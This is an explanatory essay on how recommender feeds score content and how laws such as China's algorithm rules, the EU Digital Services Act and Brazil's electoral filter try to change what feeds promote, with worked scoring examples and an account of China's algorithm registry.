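# State-set goals for recommender systems: China's algorithm rules, the EU's Digital Services Act and the question of whose values feeds serve

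## How a feed ranks items and how a law can change its goal

A recommender system is software that decides which items from a large set, such as posts or videos, a person sees and in what order. The stream it produces is a feed. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Each system has an objective, the quantity its builders want it to maximize, such as the time people spend watching. A company normally chooses the objective.

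Governments now claim a say in this choice. China's Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions), in force since March 2022, name kinds of content that feeds should promote. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the harms their feeds may cause, without naming content to promote. Both contain state-set goals, which are legal demands that a feed favour, avoid or trade off certain outcomes, beyond the removal of illegal content. The effect such a demand can have depends on which part of the recommender system it applies to.

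### From candidates to a feed

A large platform holds too many posts to examine each one whenever somebody opens the app, so the software starts with a quick, rough search for candidates. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System* (2025) describes a common method. A model turns the user and every item into lists of numbers, and the search keeps the items whose numbers are similar enough to the user's to pass a threshold. A slower, more careful model then examines these candidates, so a few irrelevant ones do little harm, but a good item that the search misses can't be shown on that visit. In the description that accompanies its published code, X (2026) lists two main sources for its "For You" feed: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from strangers found by a similarity search. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation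 in Short-Video Platforms* (2026), which simulates a video app, adds a third pool, the fastest-spreading one percent of videos.

Next, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. X's description from May 2026 lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying to, sharing and lingering on a post, as well as blocking its author or reporting it. By August the number had grown to about sixty, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the code. What users do with items is generally called engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reduces the task to asking how people like this user responded to posts like this one. The predictions are rough, and they work better across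 millions of people than for any one person. By the essay's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts they get, and on TikTok with a little over 5 percent.

Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, works in much the same way. It published an account of its system in spring 2025, amid a government push described in TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). In *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, a newspaper report on such disclosures, Wang (2025) relays a Douyin engineer's explanation that the app hardly relies on topic labels for videos or people and estimates each user's actions directly. The model finds statistical links between behaviour and features of the content but, by the company's own account, does not understand the content (Pandaily, *China's Next Wave*). A model that forecasts likes does not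 assess whether a video is accurate or uplifting, so anyone who wants the feed to favour such qualities, including a lawmaker, has to add a separate judgment from human reviewers or another model.

The system then combines its estimates into a score. It multiplies each predicted probability by a ranking weight, the number that sets how much one kind of action counts, and adds up the results. Douyin's formula has this form, and so does the one that *What Makes TikTok Tick* gives for TikTok. In X's August code, by JOPR's reading, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report minus 234. The weights multiply forecasts about a single viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so people online were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score much, because their predicted probabilities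 are small. If the model estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report the post, the post loses 0.234 points, about as much as a 47 percent chance of a like would add.

Feeds also use filters and diversity rules alongside the score. X removes duplicates, posts from blocked accounts and posts with muted words before scoring, and spam, gore and deleted posts after it. When one author has several posts, the second keeps 62.5 percent of its score, the third 43.75 percent, and so on down to a floor of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75 percent of theirs. Out of a few thousand candidates, fifty remain and thirty-five appear. According to Ganhuoku (2025), Douyin breaks up clusters of similar videos before display and checks videos more often and by stricter standards as their traffic grows.

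Finally, the user sees the feed, and their response becomes data for the next round of ranking. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* (2025) describes several models whose workings and inputs change frequently as the system learns. Early placement can matter a good deal. The simulated video app shows each new video to a few hundred people and moves it to the general pool only if more than 15 percent of them engage. People also pay more attention to items at the top, and engineers have to separate that effect from real interest. A rule that raises a video's position therefore also changes the data the system later uses to rank it.

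### The score and the price of promotion

Companies ultimately want revenue and users who come back, and some of their staff have civic aims too. These aims can't directly guide software that must choose one video in a fraction of a second, because nobody can trace the effect of a single choice on a user's loyalty a year later. Likes and finished videos can be recorded immediately, so companies use engagement as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the aims they can't measure directly.

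Engagement can be a poor proxy for value. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then switched to expected watch time because ranking by clicks had encouraged misleading thumbnails. In 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a measure that counted a reshare thirty times as much as a like. It later found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed treated outrage as a sign of interest. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) gives this gap between engagement and value as the reason platforms use many other signals in ranking.

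One more term in the formula is enough to represent a goal other than engagement:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action) + λ × v

Here v marks content that someone wants the feed to favour, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly. In an invented example, a feed has one free place and two videos that could fill it. The company weights finishing a video at 1, a like at 5 and a share at 10.

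| Action | Weight | Chance for A | Points for A | Chance for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Like | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Share | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | | 0.70 |

A ranks above B. If only B is marked as promoted, v is 1 for B and 0 for A. B's score then becomes 0.70 + λ, so B ranks above A when λ exceeds 0.30.

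That threshold is the predicted engagement lost by showing B instead of A, 0.30 points, which at the company's weights is worth as much as a 3 percent chance of a share. Whoever sets λ decides how much predicted engagement the feed will give up for one full mark. If λ is 0.30 or less, a full mark can change the order of two videos only when their engagement scores are less than 0.30 points apart. If a reviewer gave B only half a mark, a v of 0.5, λ would have to exceed 0.60 to put B ahead of A. The mark also has no effect on a video that the candidate search never fetched, so a rule that changes only the score may not help the videos it is meant to promote.

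The forecast loss of 0.30 from replacing A with B is a drop in the company's score, not a measure of what the viewer loses. A viewer who would have been happier with B loses nothing by the swap. The size of the drop also depends on the company's weights. If the company lowered the share weight from 10 to 1.5, A would score 0.745 and B 0.615, and a λ just above 0.13 would be enough to rank B above A. The company can therefore make it easier or harder for a promoted value to change the ranking without changing λ.

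Facebook faced this trade-off when pursuing a goal of its own. Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that in early 2021 the company used surveys of its users to train models to recognise posts that were "bad for the world", which it wanted the feed to demote. The first successful model suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version. In the notation above, such posts had a negative v, and the weaker version used a lower λ.

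### Five ways for a law to act on the same two videos

The most direct approach is to *add a promoted value* to the score. The law specifies which content to favour, and the company marks B as such content. The Provisions come closest to this approach. The effect depends largely on whether the law fixes λ as well as v. If the company adds the value but sets λ at 0.01, A still leads by 0.29 and the ranking doesn't change for this viewer.

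A legislature can also *forbid a signal or a design*. Suppose it bars companies from ranking by predicted shares. A now leads by 0.70 to 0.60. If it also bars predicted completion, only likes remain, and B wins by 0.25 to 0.20. B wins without any official favoring it, because the law removed the measurements on which A did well.

Brazil is a recent example of a state forbidding a feed design. Its Superior Electoral Court requires any provider with a recommender system to keep candidates' profiles and posts out of algorithmic distribution. On 16 August 2026, the first day of the official campaign, X turned on a filter that removes posts by candidates' registered accounts from the For You feeds of users who do not follow them (The Brazilian Report, 2026). If B were a candidate's video and the viewer not a follower, the filter would keep B out of the viewer's feed whatever its score. Brazilian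 electoral doctrine treats campaign exposure as a rationed resource that candidates must account for, whereas a feed provides it without charge. Paid promotion remains legal if the buyer discloses the campaign's tax number.

A law can also *reserve prominent places* in the feed. If it sets aside the top slot for marked content, B gets that slot whether its score is 0.70 or 0.07. The company has no limit on how much engagement it may lose there, but it ranks the other slots as before. Companies already use fixed places in feeds for things they want seen. X, for example, puts account suggestions in the sixth position and prompts at the top. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), its compliance plan under the electoral court's rules, provides for election notices in the timeline and in search a week before the first round and on election day.

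The law can also *give users an option*, such as a switch to newest-first order. If B was posted an hour after A, people who use the switch see B first, while everyone else still sees A first because the company's objective still ranks their feed. Diantao's *点淘算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, the algorithm notice of a Chinese shopping-video app, points users to a privacy setting where they can manage personalised recommendations. The effect of such a setting depends on how many taps it takes to reach and on what ranking replaces the personalised one.

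Last, the law can *require the company to assess and reduce harms* without singling out either video. The company has to study the effects of its ranking, decide which are harmful, and act on them. If it found that videos like A spread dangerous dares, it could cut A's score by more than 30 percent, which would put B ahead. It could instead lower the share weight for every item, or decide that a warning label is enough. The DSA places such a duty on very large online platforms.

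X's Brazilian plan is an example of such an assessment. It lists twelve risks to the election and grades each for probability and severity. Electoral deepfakes get a 4 for both. The amplification of harmful content by the recommender system gets a 3 for both, which the plan labels a low risk even before any safeguards are counted. The safeguards listed for it are eligibility rules for recommended posts, safety models, a blocklist for trending topics, product tests and the public source code. X chose the method and assigned the grades itself, and a duty to assess harms is weak unless somebody has the power to reject the assessment. According to The Brazilian Report, the court's chief justice had trimmed an earlier draft of the rules in the platforms' favour, and the final version requires no external audit.

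All five forms above leave A and B online and change how videos reach people who did not ask for them, which differs from ordinary removal of illegal content. If A were illegal, the company would take it down, and nobody could find it by search, on its maker's page or through a link. The feed would still rank the remaining videos with the same weights, for the same objective. Judge Renata Gil, the Brazilian court's director of international affairs, defended the election filter by saying the court had not asked X to remove any candidate's posts, only to stop recommending them to people who do not follow the candidate. Sarah B. Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called the filter censorship.

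Gil's distinction holds in law, but less firmly in its effect on reach. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and reduced the chance that a user sees it when it comes up in the feed. A 10 percent reduction made almost no difference, but a 20 percent reduction cut the post's reach tenfold and confined it to its author's immediate circle. He cautions that the specific figures do not matter, only that the effect can be sudden and hard to predict. People who post often cannot detect a demotion, because reach varies so much. A rule about ranking can therefore silence a little-known speaker almost as thoroughly as deletion would. However, a voter who looks for the candidate will still find every post, and Brazil's rule is public and applies to all candidates alike.

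### What remains when the state sets no goal

In a country with no law on feeds, λ is zero for the state's preferences, but people still choose the weights for finishing, liking and sharing a video. In the example, a share has ten times the weight of a finished video. If the weights are changed to 0.1 for finishing, 5 for a like and 1 for a share, A scores 0.28 and B 0.295, so B takes the place without any promoted mark. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes that teams of people choose, evaluate and keep revising a recommender's objectives. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, written after Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, observes that platforms tend to change their weights frequently and that Twitter had already altered its file once since the release.

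When a company revises its ranking weights, it can be making a decision about public life, such as how much anger its users see. In August 2026 X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded to research covered in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds, because angry replies led the system to show more of the same. He said X had given that prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts and ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but he gave no measurements for the drop. In JOPR's reading of the code, the reply weight is 20 instead of 5 for posts by accounts that follow each other. That is four times as much, so "15x" may be loose shorthand for the 15 points added.

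A company's choices shape its feed's ranking, though engineers often prefer to attribute the results to the data. The data records responses to what the feed has already shown, and the company has decided which responses count. Narayanan finds in Facebook's internal documents the attitude that the algorithm will detect whatever users want more of, so no employee needs a view on what deserves to spread. Newest-first order also favours some accounts over others, because those that post most often and at the right hour get more attention, and popular accounts still grow more popular. Users also miss posts at random. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began to rank its feed, users were missing 70 percent of the posts in it.

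A feed always has a goal, and four parties can claim a say in it, including the company, the user and the state. The company builds the system, pays for it and makes money from the attention it attracts. In the example, it wants video A. The user spends time on the feed, and the record of the user's behaviour makes prediction possible. The scores of 1.00 and 0.70 do not show which video the user would want on reflection. The state can compel the other parties, and it may want video B for reasons that range from protecting an orderly election to promoting praise of itself.

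The wider public includes people who never open the app. Companies can easily miss harm to these people when they test a new ranking by giving it to one random group of users and comparing that group with the rest. If the new ranking damages elections or journalism, the damage affects both groups, so the comparison doesn't detect it. There is evidence that a feed can affect politics. Nature Asia (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who got the algorithmic feed engaged more, moved toward conservative policy priorities and more often followed conservative activists. Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed barely changed their views, which suggests that the influence outlasts the exposure. The experiment measured attitudes,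 not votes, but changes in users' attitudes can also affect politics for people who don't use the platform.

States usually say that they speak for this public. They may, but a state's aims can differ from the public's. X's Brazilian plan allows for this by listing politically motivated requests from governments among its twelve risks to the election, along with deepfakes and fake accounts.

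## What China's rules tell feeds to promote

Chinese regulators acted against feeds several years before they wrote the Provisions. In April 2018 they made app stores withdraw Toutiao, a news app and then ByteDance's best-known product, for three weeks, and ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app permanently. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in an open letter, writing that he had failed to see that technology must be guided by socialist core values and should spread "positive energy", the official term for uplifting content that supports party-approved values. Su Hua, a co-founder of the short-video app Kuaishou, similarly said that an algorithm's values are those of the people behind it, as quoted in the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2022).

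The policy's slogan comes from Xi Jinping, China's leader, who called for using "mainstream values", meaning values the party approves, to steer algorithms. Wan Xinrong, in *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, reads the slogan as a claim to lead and manage online opinion and to set its terms. In December 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued content rules that encouraged platforms to display content reflecting these values prominently. In August 2021 it published a draft of the Provisions for comment. Four months later, it and three other authorities issued the final text, which made such display mandatory.

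### Duties, bans and switches

Article 6 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy" (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The Provisions define neither term. The nearest thing to a definition is a list of encouraged content in a draft revision of China's general internet rules, *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026). The list includes socialist core values, revolutionary culture, traditional Chinese culture, economic achievements and national unity.

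Article 6 roughly indicates which videos a company should mark (v in the scoring formula) but not how much the mark should count (λ). A company could mark every patriotic video and set λ close to zero, and nothing in Article 6 would show that it had done too little.

Article 11 is more specific and requires providers to "vigorously present" mainstream values on front pages, in hot-search lists (public lists of the topics drawing the most attention), in selected topics and in pop-up windows. Providers must also set up a mechanism for manual intervention, so an editor can put an item in one of these places regardless of its score. The article does not set how many places approved items should fill. Still, a hot-search list is the same for everyone, so officials can inspect it far more easily than millions of personal feeds.

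Article 8 forbids recommendation models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and requires companies to check their models and results regularly. Read strictly, this could rule out training a model to maximise watch time, since such a model does better the longer people stay. But the article contains no measure of addiction, and a company can reply that people stay because they enjoy the videos.

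Article 10 bars companies from recording unlawful or harmful keywords as a user's interests, or from recommending content based on them. For example, a company must not list "gambling" in the profile of someone who has watched many gambling clips. The ban suits a system that sorts people by named interests better than a feed like Douyin's, which hardly uses topic labels. Douyin's model can learn that this person finishes gambling clips without using a "gambling" label. To stop the model from promoting those clips, the company has to remove them or rank them lower.

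The 2021 draft of the article also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", and the final version dropped that phrase. Article 12, meanwhile, went from a duty to an encouragement. It recommends removing duplicates and spreading similar items apart. (The English translation has "de-weighting" for the first of these, but the Chinese term means taking out repeats.)

Article 17 requires providers to give users either a way to stop the service from targeting their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendation. If a user turns recommendation off, the provider must stop it immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that describe them. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a 2022 Chinese commentary available in English from CSIS, welcomes the off switch as a world first and discusses the difficulty of putting it into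 practice.

Turning off personalisation works against the company's objective much more than the state's. Users who do so remove their own history from the ranking, but they still see the same front page and hot-search list as everyone else. Article 11 requires mainstream values to appear in those places, and the Provisions give users no way to opt out of that.

### Whose intervention counts as manipulation

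Article 14 bans fake accounts, likes and comments. It also forbids providers to use algorithms to hide information, recommend something excessively, manipulate topic lists or search rankings, control hot searches, or influence public opinion online. These bans are hard to reconcile with Article 11, which tells providers to promote content that fits "mainstream values" in prominent places, including hot searches and topic lists.

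Suppose a singer's divorce is the most searched topic of the afternoon, a rocket launch is ninth, and an editor moves the launch to the top. Under Article 11, the editor has used manual intervention to present mainstream values. Under the literal wording of Article 14, the company may have manipulated a topic list and influenced public opinion. If the singer's agency had paid the editor to make the same change so that fewer people noticed the divorce, anyone would call it manipulation.

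The two articles are hard to separate by their means, even though Article 14 concerns algorithms and Article 11 mentions manual intervention. Article 6 requires companies to adjust the algorithm itself in favour of positive energy, and a hot-search list is the output of an algorithm even after an editor has changed it. Separating them by purpose looks more promising, because the Chinese sentence can be read as forbidding these interventions only when they serve to influence opinion or to escape supervision. But guiding opinion is a stated purpose of promoting mainstream values, so the rocket launch remains a problem.

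The remaining difference is authority. An intervention counts as guidance if the state wants it, and as manipulation if a company, a celebrity's agency or a crowd of fake accounts wants it. The 2026 draft comes close to making this distinction explicit. Article 14 bars the use of algorithms to *influence* online opinion, while the draft would bar their use to *disrupt* it, according to the official summary that Yicai (2026) published. An editor who promotes the rocket launch influences opinion, but the regulator would hardly consider that disruption.

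Part of this distinction is defensible. Sold rankings and automated clicks deceive people who take a hot-search list for a record of public interest, and banning these practices protects them. But a list shaped by officials can mislead readers in the same way unless it carries a notice of what they added or removed.

The industry has had to write instructions that satisfy both articles. *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025), a voluntary standard from the Internet Society of China that Kuaishou and the e-commerce company Alibaba helped to draft, requires the content and order of a hot list to be objective and fair. The same clause calls for human review of the list and a filter that removes illegal items and anything that policy documents treat as unsuitable for wide publicity. The order can be objective only for the topics that pass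 the filter.

In March 2025, executives of Alibaba, Weibo (a microblogging site similar to X), Kuaishou and other companies spoke about better algorithms at an official forum in the southern city of Nanning. China Daily's *Algorithm discussion goes viral* (2025) reports that a topic about algorithms reached Weibo's top search list the same day. An outsider cannot tell from the list whether many people were curious about the topic or an editor put it there, as Article 11 would allow and even favour.

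### Small fines and borrowed penalties

Article 31 of the Provisions sets out the penalties for addictive models, harmful tags, manipulated rankings and missing off switches. If another law or administrative regulation already covers the breach, the authorities apply that. Otherwise, they issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for the company to fix the problem. They suspend the company's information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious.

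The maximum fine is about 13,600 US dollars at early 2025 exchange rates, which is too little to make a large platform change its ranking. The suspension is a more serious threat, because a feed that cannot add new posts soon loses its audience.

Breaches of Articles 6 and 11 fall under Article 32, which sets no penalty of its own and refers the authorities to "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules". The table lists this kind of referral as "Other rules". The Provisions therefore set no fine for breaching the duty to promote mainstream values, which is their most distinctive part. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) differs on this point.

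| Duty (article in the final text) | Penalty in the 2021 draft | Penalty in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Promote mainstream values (6) | Other rules | Other rules |
| Show them in prominent places (11) | Fine | Other rules |
| No addictive models (8) | Fine | Fine |
| No harmful user tags (10) | Fine | Fine |
| Remove repeats, spread out similar items (12) | Fine | None |
| No manipulated rankings (14) | Fine | Fine |
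| An off switch (17) | Other rules | Fine |
| Tags that users can delete (17) | Fine | Fine |

Under the draft, a company could be fined for showing too little "positive energy" on its front page, but not for failing to let users turn off recommendations. The final Provisions reversed this. Their fines are also higher than the draft's, which ranged from 5,000 to 30,000 yuan.

The 2019 content rules already covered prominent places, so the drafters may have thought a second penalty for the same failing unnecessary. Its absence therefore doesn't show that the state cares more about switches than about values. Regulators have used the older rules against hot-search lists, including those of Weibo and Kuaishou in September 2025.

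### From a slogan to a ranking weight

Companies get most of their detailed instructions from campaigns, in which several ministries pick a set of problems and give platforms a few months to fix them. The CAC announced one on algorithms, the "Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms" special action, in April 2022 (notice adapted into English by Webster, 2022). A larger one ran from 12 November 2024 to 14 February 2025. According to TechNode, its targets included repetitive recommendations, manipulated trending topics, price discrimination against loyal customers, and delivery apps that leave riders too little time. The notice for this campaign also listed a lack of "positive and beneficial" algorithmic services as a problem.

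*“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, an article by Cai Ming for the law firm Guantao, covers the items on the campaign's checklist that apply to feeds. A platform may not force new users to pick interests, and it must show them the tags it uses. If a user turns recommendations off, the rest of the app must still work normally, and the platform may not repeatedly show pop-ups urging them to turn recommendations back on. If a user presses "not interested", the platform must show similar items less often.

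Platforms must publish the principles they use to rank hot-search lists, with worked examples. For official inspections, they must also keep logs of each topic's time and position and the data behind its popularity score. Therefore, only the authorities can check whether a given topic's rank follows the published principles.

All of this is specific enough for an engineer to implement. But the items Cai lists on feeds and hot lists set no comparable requirement for positive energy, such as a share of the front page or a minimum weight. The industry standard of November 2025 has the same gap. It instructs companies to identify good content and recommend it more, and to assess whether the output is "healthy" and "positive". But the measures it suggests for recommender systems are the range of content covered, the match with users' interests, and user satisfaction.

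Companies have filled the gap themselves, and Weibo has described its method in the most detail. *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025) reports what its chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said at a session of the Nanning forum that a bureau of the CAC had organised. He said that in 2024 Weibo began a scheme with media organisations to get more positive-energy topics onto the hot-search list and give them more traffic. Media accounts can label their posts with tags such as "original", "warm", "rumour refuted", "theme publicity" and "official response", and Weibo gives original posts extra weight in recommendations based on these labels.

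In the formula, the label helps determine v, and λ is the extra weight. Weibo lets outlets label their own posts, which saves it some reviewing but gives them partial control over a score that benefits them. A provincial newspaper can also claim a bonus that an ordinary user with the same facts cannot. Wang Gaofei's published remarks include no figure for λ.

He did report that in the second half of 2024, the number of media-led topics among Weibo's top ten hot searches was 90 percent higher than in the preceding period. Over the whole year, he said, 96 percent of the social and current-affairs topics on the list came from the media. The first figure suggests a real change, but without a starting number, the increase could be from 10 topics to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900.

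The second figure is weaker evidence for the effect of the weights. Article 13 of the Provisions bars platforms from carrying news from publishers the state has not approved, so most current-affairs topics would probably trace back to approved outlets even if λ were zero. Wang Gaofei was also addressing regulators, who would have welcomed a high number.

Kuaishou's co-founder Yang Yuanxi told the same forum that the company was building a "positive energy matrix" around mainstream media and government accounts and adjusting its algorithm to spread their content more widely. For 2025, Kuaishou promised 100 billion yuan in traffic and 1 billion yuan in cash for trustworthy and high-quality material, according to Sixth Tone's *Positive Spin*.

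A promise of traffic can constrain a company more than a fixed weight does. With a fixed λ, a dull video still loses to a lively one if the gap in predicted engagement is wide enough. A company that has promised a certain amount of exposure has to raise λ or reserve places until the chosen videos have received it. Kuaishou's traffic contribution is hard to value, because the company set the price itself. The cash is easier to judge and comes to 10,000 times the highest fine in the Provisions, so fear of that fine can't explain the spending. A wish to stay on good terms with the authorities or the commercial value of a cleaner app might explain it. Sixth Tone found users who welcomed the platforms' reforms and others who thought the disclosures too vague.

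### The gossip penalties

In September 2025 the CAC announced that Beijing's internet regulator, acting under CAC guidance, had penalised Weibo and Kuaishou. Luo and Li (2025) report in *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* that the two companies' trending lists had contained large amounts of celebrity gossip and trivial content. The regulator issued warnings, set a deadline for correction and required action against the people responsible. Earlier that month it had penalised Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle platform, over its trending list. Luo and Li describe the 2019 content rules as the legal foundation for such enforcement. Article 32 allows enforcement under those rules when a platform fails to comply with Article 11.

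The offence was the mix of items on the list. Celebrity gossip is not illegal in itself, and the announcement did not accuse the companies of selling places on the list. Even a list that measured public curiosity perfectly could have drawn the same penalty if the public was curious about actors.

The case is consistent with Weibo's figures from six months earlier, because the 96 percent referred only to social and current-affairs topics. Media outlets could dominate that part of the list while film stars filled the rest, and extra weight for official news would not necessarily have removed the stars. After the penalty, Weibo promised to upgrade its algorithms and put topics of public value ahead of celebrity trivia. Kuaishou promised tighter control and more varied topics.

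From penalties of this kind, companies learn something about λ that Article 6 leaves out: the present mixture has too much gossip in it. They don't learn how much would be acceptable, so a cautious company will cut more than it has to. Article 14 forbids excessive recommendation, and in principle a regulator could apply it to a front page filled with official news. But the September cases all penalized too much gossip, and Xi's instructions point in the same direction. In November 2025 he told the party's Politburo that platforms should become conscious spreaders of positive energy, according to People's Daily (2025).

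### Tools for leaving the cocoon

The campaign also took up users' complaints about the "information cocoon", the narrow range of content that results when a feed keeps recommending what somebody already likes. In a May 2025 television report, *算法推荐带来“信息茧房”*, a woman says her father, who likes health advice, now gets almost nothing else on his phone. A university teacher in the same report says his feed gets narrower the longer he scrolls.

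On 22 May 2025 the CAC published an account of what platforms had done about this. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, lists the main changes. Douyin added a page where users can see what they recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu built something similar, with an "Explore More" button meant to take users out of their bubble with one tap. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and the video site Bilibili also changed their features. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had told the Nanning forum that it was working on a way to assess the overall variety of a user's content and on categories that users could set.

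Platforms have a commercial reason to do some of this. Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, said at the forum that people soon tire of a single kind of content. He said the company had therefore given its model more than a hundred goals and made it respond faster to what users search for. Variety that prevents boredom raises engagement, but platforms have less commercial reason to show users content they would scroll past, even if they would benefit from it.

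A CAC official said in May 2025 that the features still worked poorly and that much of the recommended content was low quality. MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) took the statement as a sign that supervision would become stricter.

More than a year later, in September 2026, the party newspaper Guangming Daily published a blunter assessment by two researchers at the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie. In *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”* (2026), they write that platforms bury the tools deep in their settings menus and almost never mention them in the feed, so very few people use them. Those who do get what the two call a day trip outside the cocoon. Unless users respond strongly to the new material straight away, the feed narrows again to their old interests.

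The article gives no usage figures, and the claim about shrinking rests on the researchers' own observation. Still, one would expect it from how feeds work. If a football fan taps the button, gets ten videos on astronomy and skips eight of them, the model lowers its estimates for astronomy and football ranks higher again. The button changes which videos she sees for a few minutes but doesn't change the ranking weights. A tool with a lasting effect would have to change the objective, for example by giving points for variety even when the user's first reaction is cool.

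Wang Yanli and Zhang want regulators to encourage "public value" measures in ranking, such as diversity, "knowledge health" and the authority of the source. They also want platforms to keep a whitelist of national research institutes, leading universities, well-known scholars and reliable science media, whose posts would start with a higher weight. After an article on a disputed scientific question, they suggest, the feed should offer a good article arguing another side.

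The whitelist conflicts somewhat with the aim of diversity. It would bring the football fan better astronomy content, but only from sources approved beforehand, and a feed can cover forty subjects while presenting one opinion on each. The researchers' institute exists to spread science, so it also stands to benefit from the rule they recommend. The rule could still be reasonable for science videos, where institutional expertise matters a lot. It would be more troubling for political news, where "authority of the source" could simply mean official media.

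### The 2026 draft of the wider rules

The Provisions have kept their original form. An OECD catalogue entry, *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2025), still described the original order when an analyst updated it in December 2025. Change is more likely to come through the general rules on internet information services, which date from 2000 and rank higher than the Provisions. On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a complete revision of those rules, in 94 articles, for a second round of public comment, which closed on 2 August.

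The draft is milder than Article 6 on promotion, since the state only "encourages" companies and users to spread the approved kinds of content. It does, however, bar companies from showing "harmful" information in prominent places. This category is broad and separate from the draft's list of illegal content. Examples in the draft include sensational treatment of major policies, emergencies and big criminal cases. A company can comply by leaving a contested subject off the front page altogether. The draft would not repeal Article 11, so companies would still have to fill that page with mainstream values.

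The draft would also require platforms to demote some accounts. According to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), platforms would have to build models that give early warning of online abuse. When they detect a risk, they would act against the suspicious accounts, for example by rechecking users' identities and limiting the accounts' traffic. If views, comments or complaints on the material rise sharply, they would also have to report it to the authorities. The aim is to protect people from mobs, and the draft adds tools for victims, such as ways to block all private messages and save evidence quickly. But comments and complaints also rise suddenly during a genuine scandal, and a model that predicts behaviour is poorly suited to distinguishing scandal from abuse.

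The draft's penalties would go well beyond 100,000 yuan. It would create a blacklist of seriously untrustworthy companies and people, whom the authorities could restrict or ban from providing internet information services. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the broadcaster that the list would stop offenders from closing one business and opening another under a new name.

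## What China's algorithm registry records and what it leaves out

The Provisions created an algorithm registry, a filing system under the CAC, because officials need to know which algorithms a company runs before they can check whether it meets these duties. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces the Provisions to officials' alarm that Toutiao was weakening the party's power to choose which stories reached readers. Despite that concern, the registry's public entries barely record what each feed promotes, and it is uncertain whether the confidential part does.

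### Who files, and when

Article 24 covers recommendation services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", but the Provisions define neither term. Liu Tianlong (2025) writes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that companies have to look to other rules for guidance, such as the CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments. Those rules list forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video and livestreaming, along with any other service that lets the public voice opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity, so they cover nearly every large feed in China.

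The company that offers the service must file, even if someone else designed the algorithm. Within ten working days of launch, it must submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. If the documents are complete, the CAC or its provincial office must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry within 30 working days. Otherwise, it must refuse the filing within the same period and give the reason. The company must display the number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the entry. It has ten working days to report any change in the filed information, and 20 to cancel the filing after closing the service.

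A company that never files risks a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, the same as one that builds an addictive model. If a company obtained its filing number by hiding facts or submitting false documents, the authorities cancel the filing and, in serious cases, can impose the same fine and suspend updates to the service. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a comparison of the Chinese and British registers, reports that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine.

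### Notification or approval

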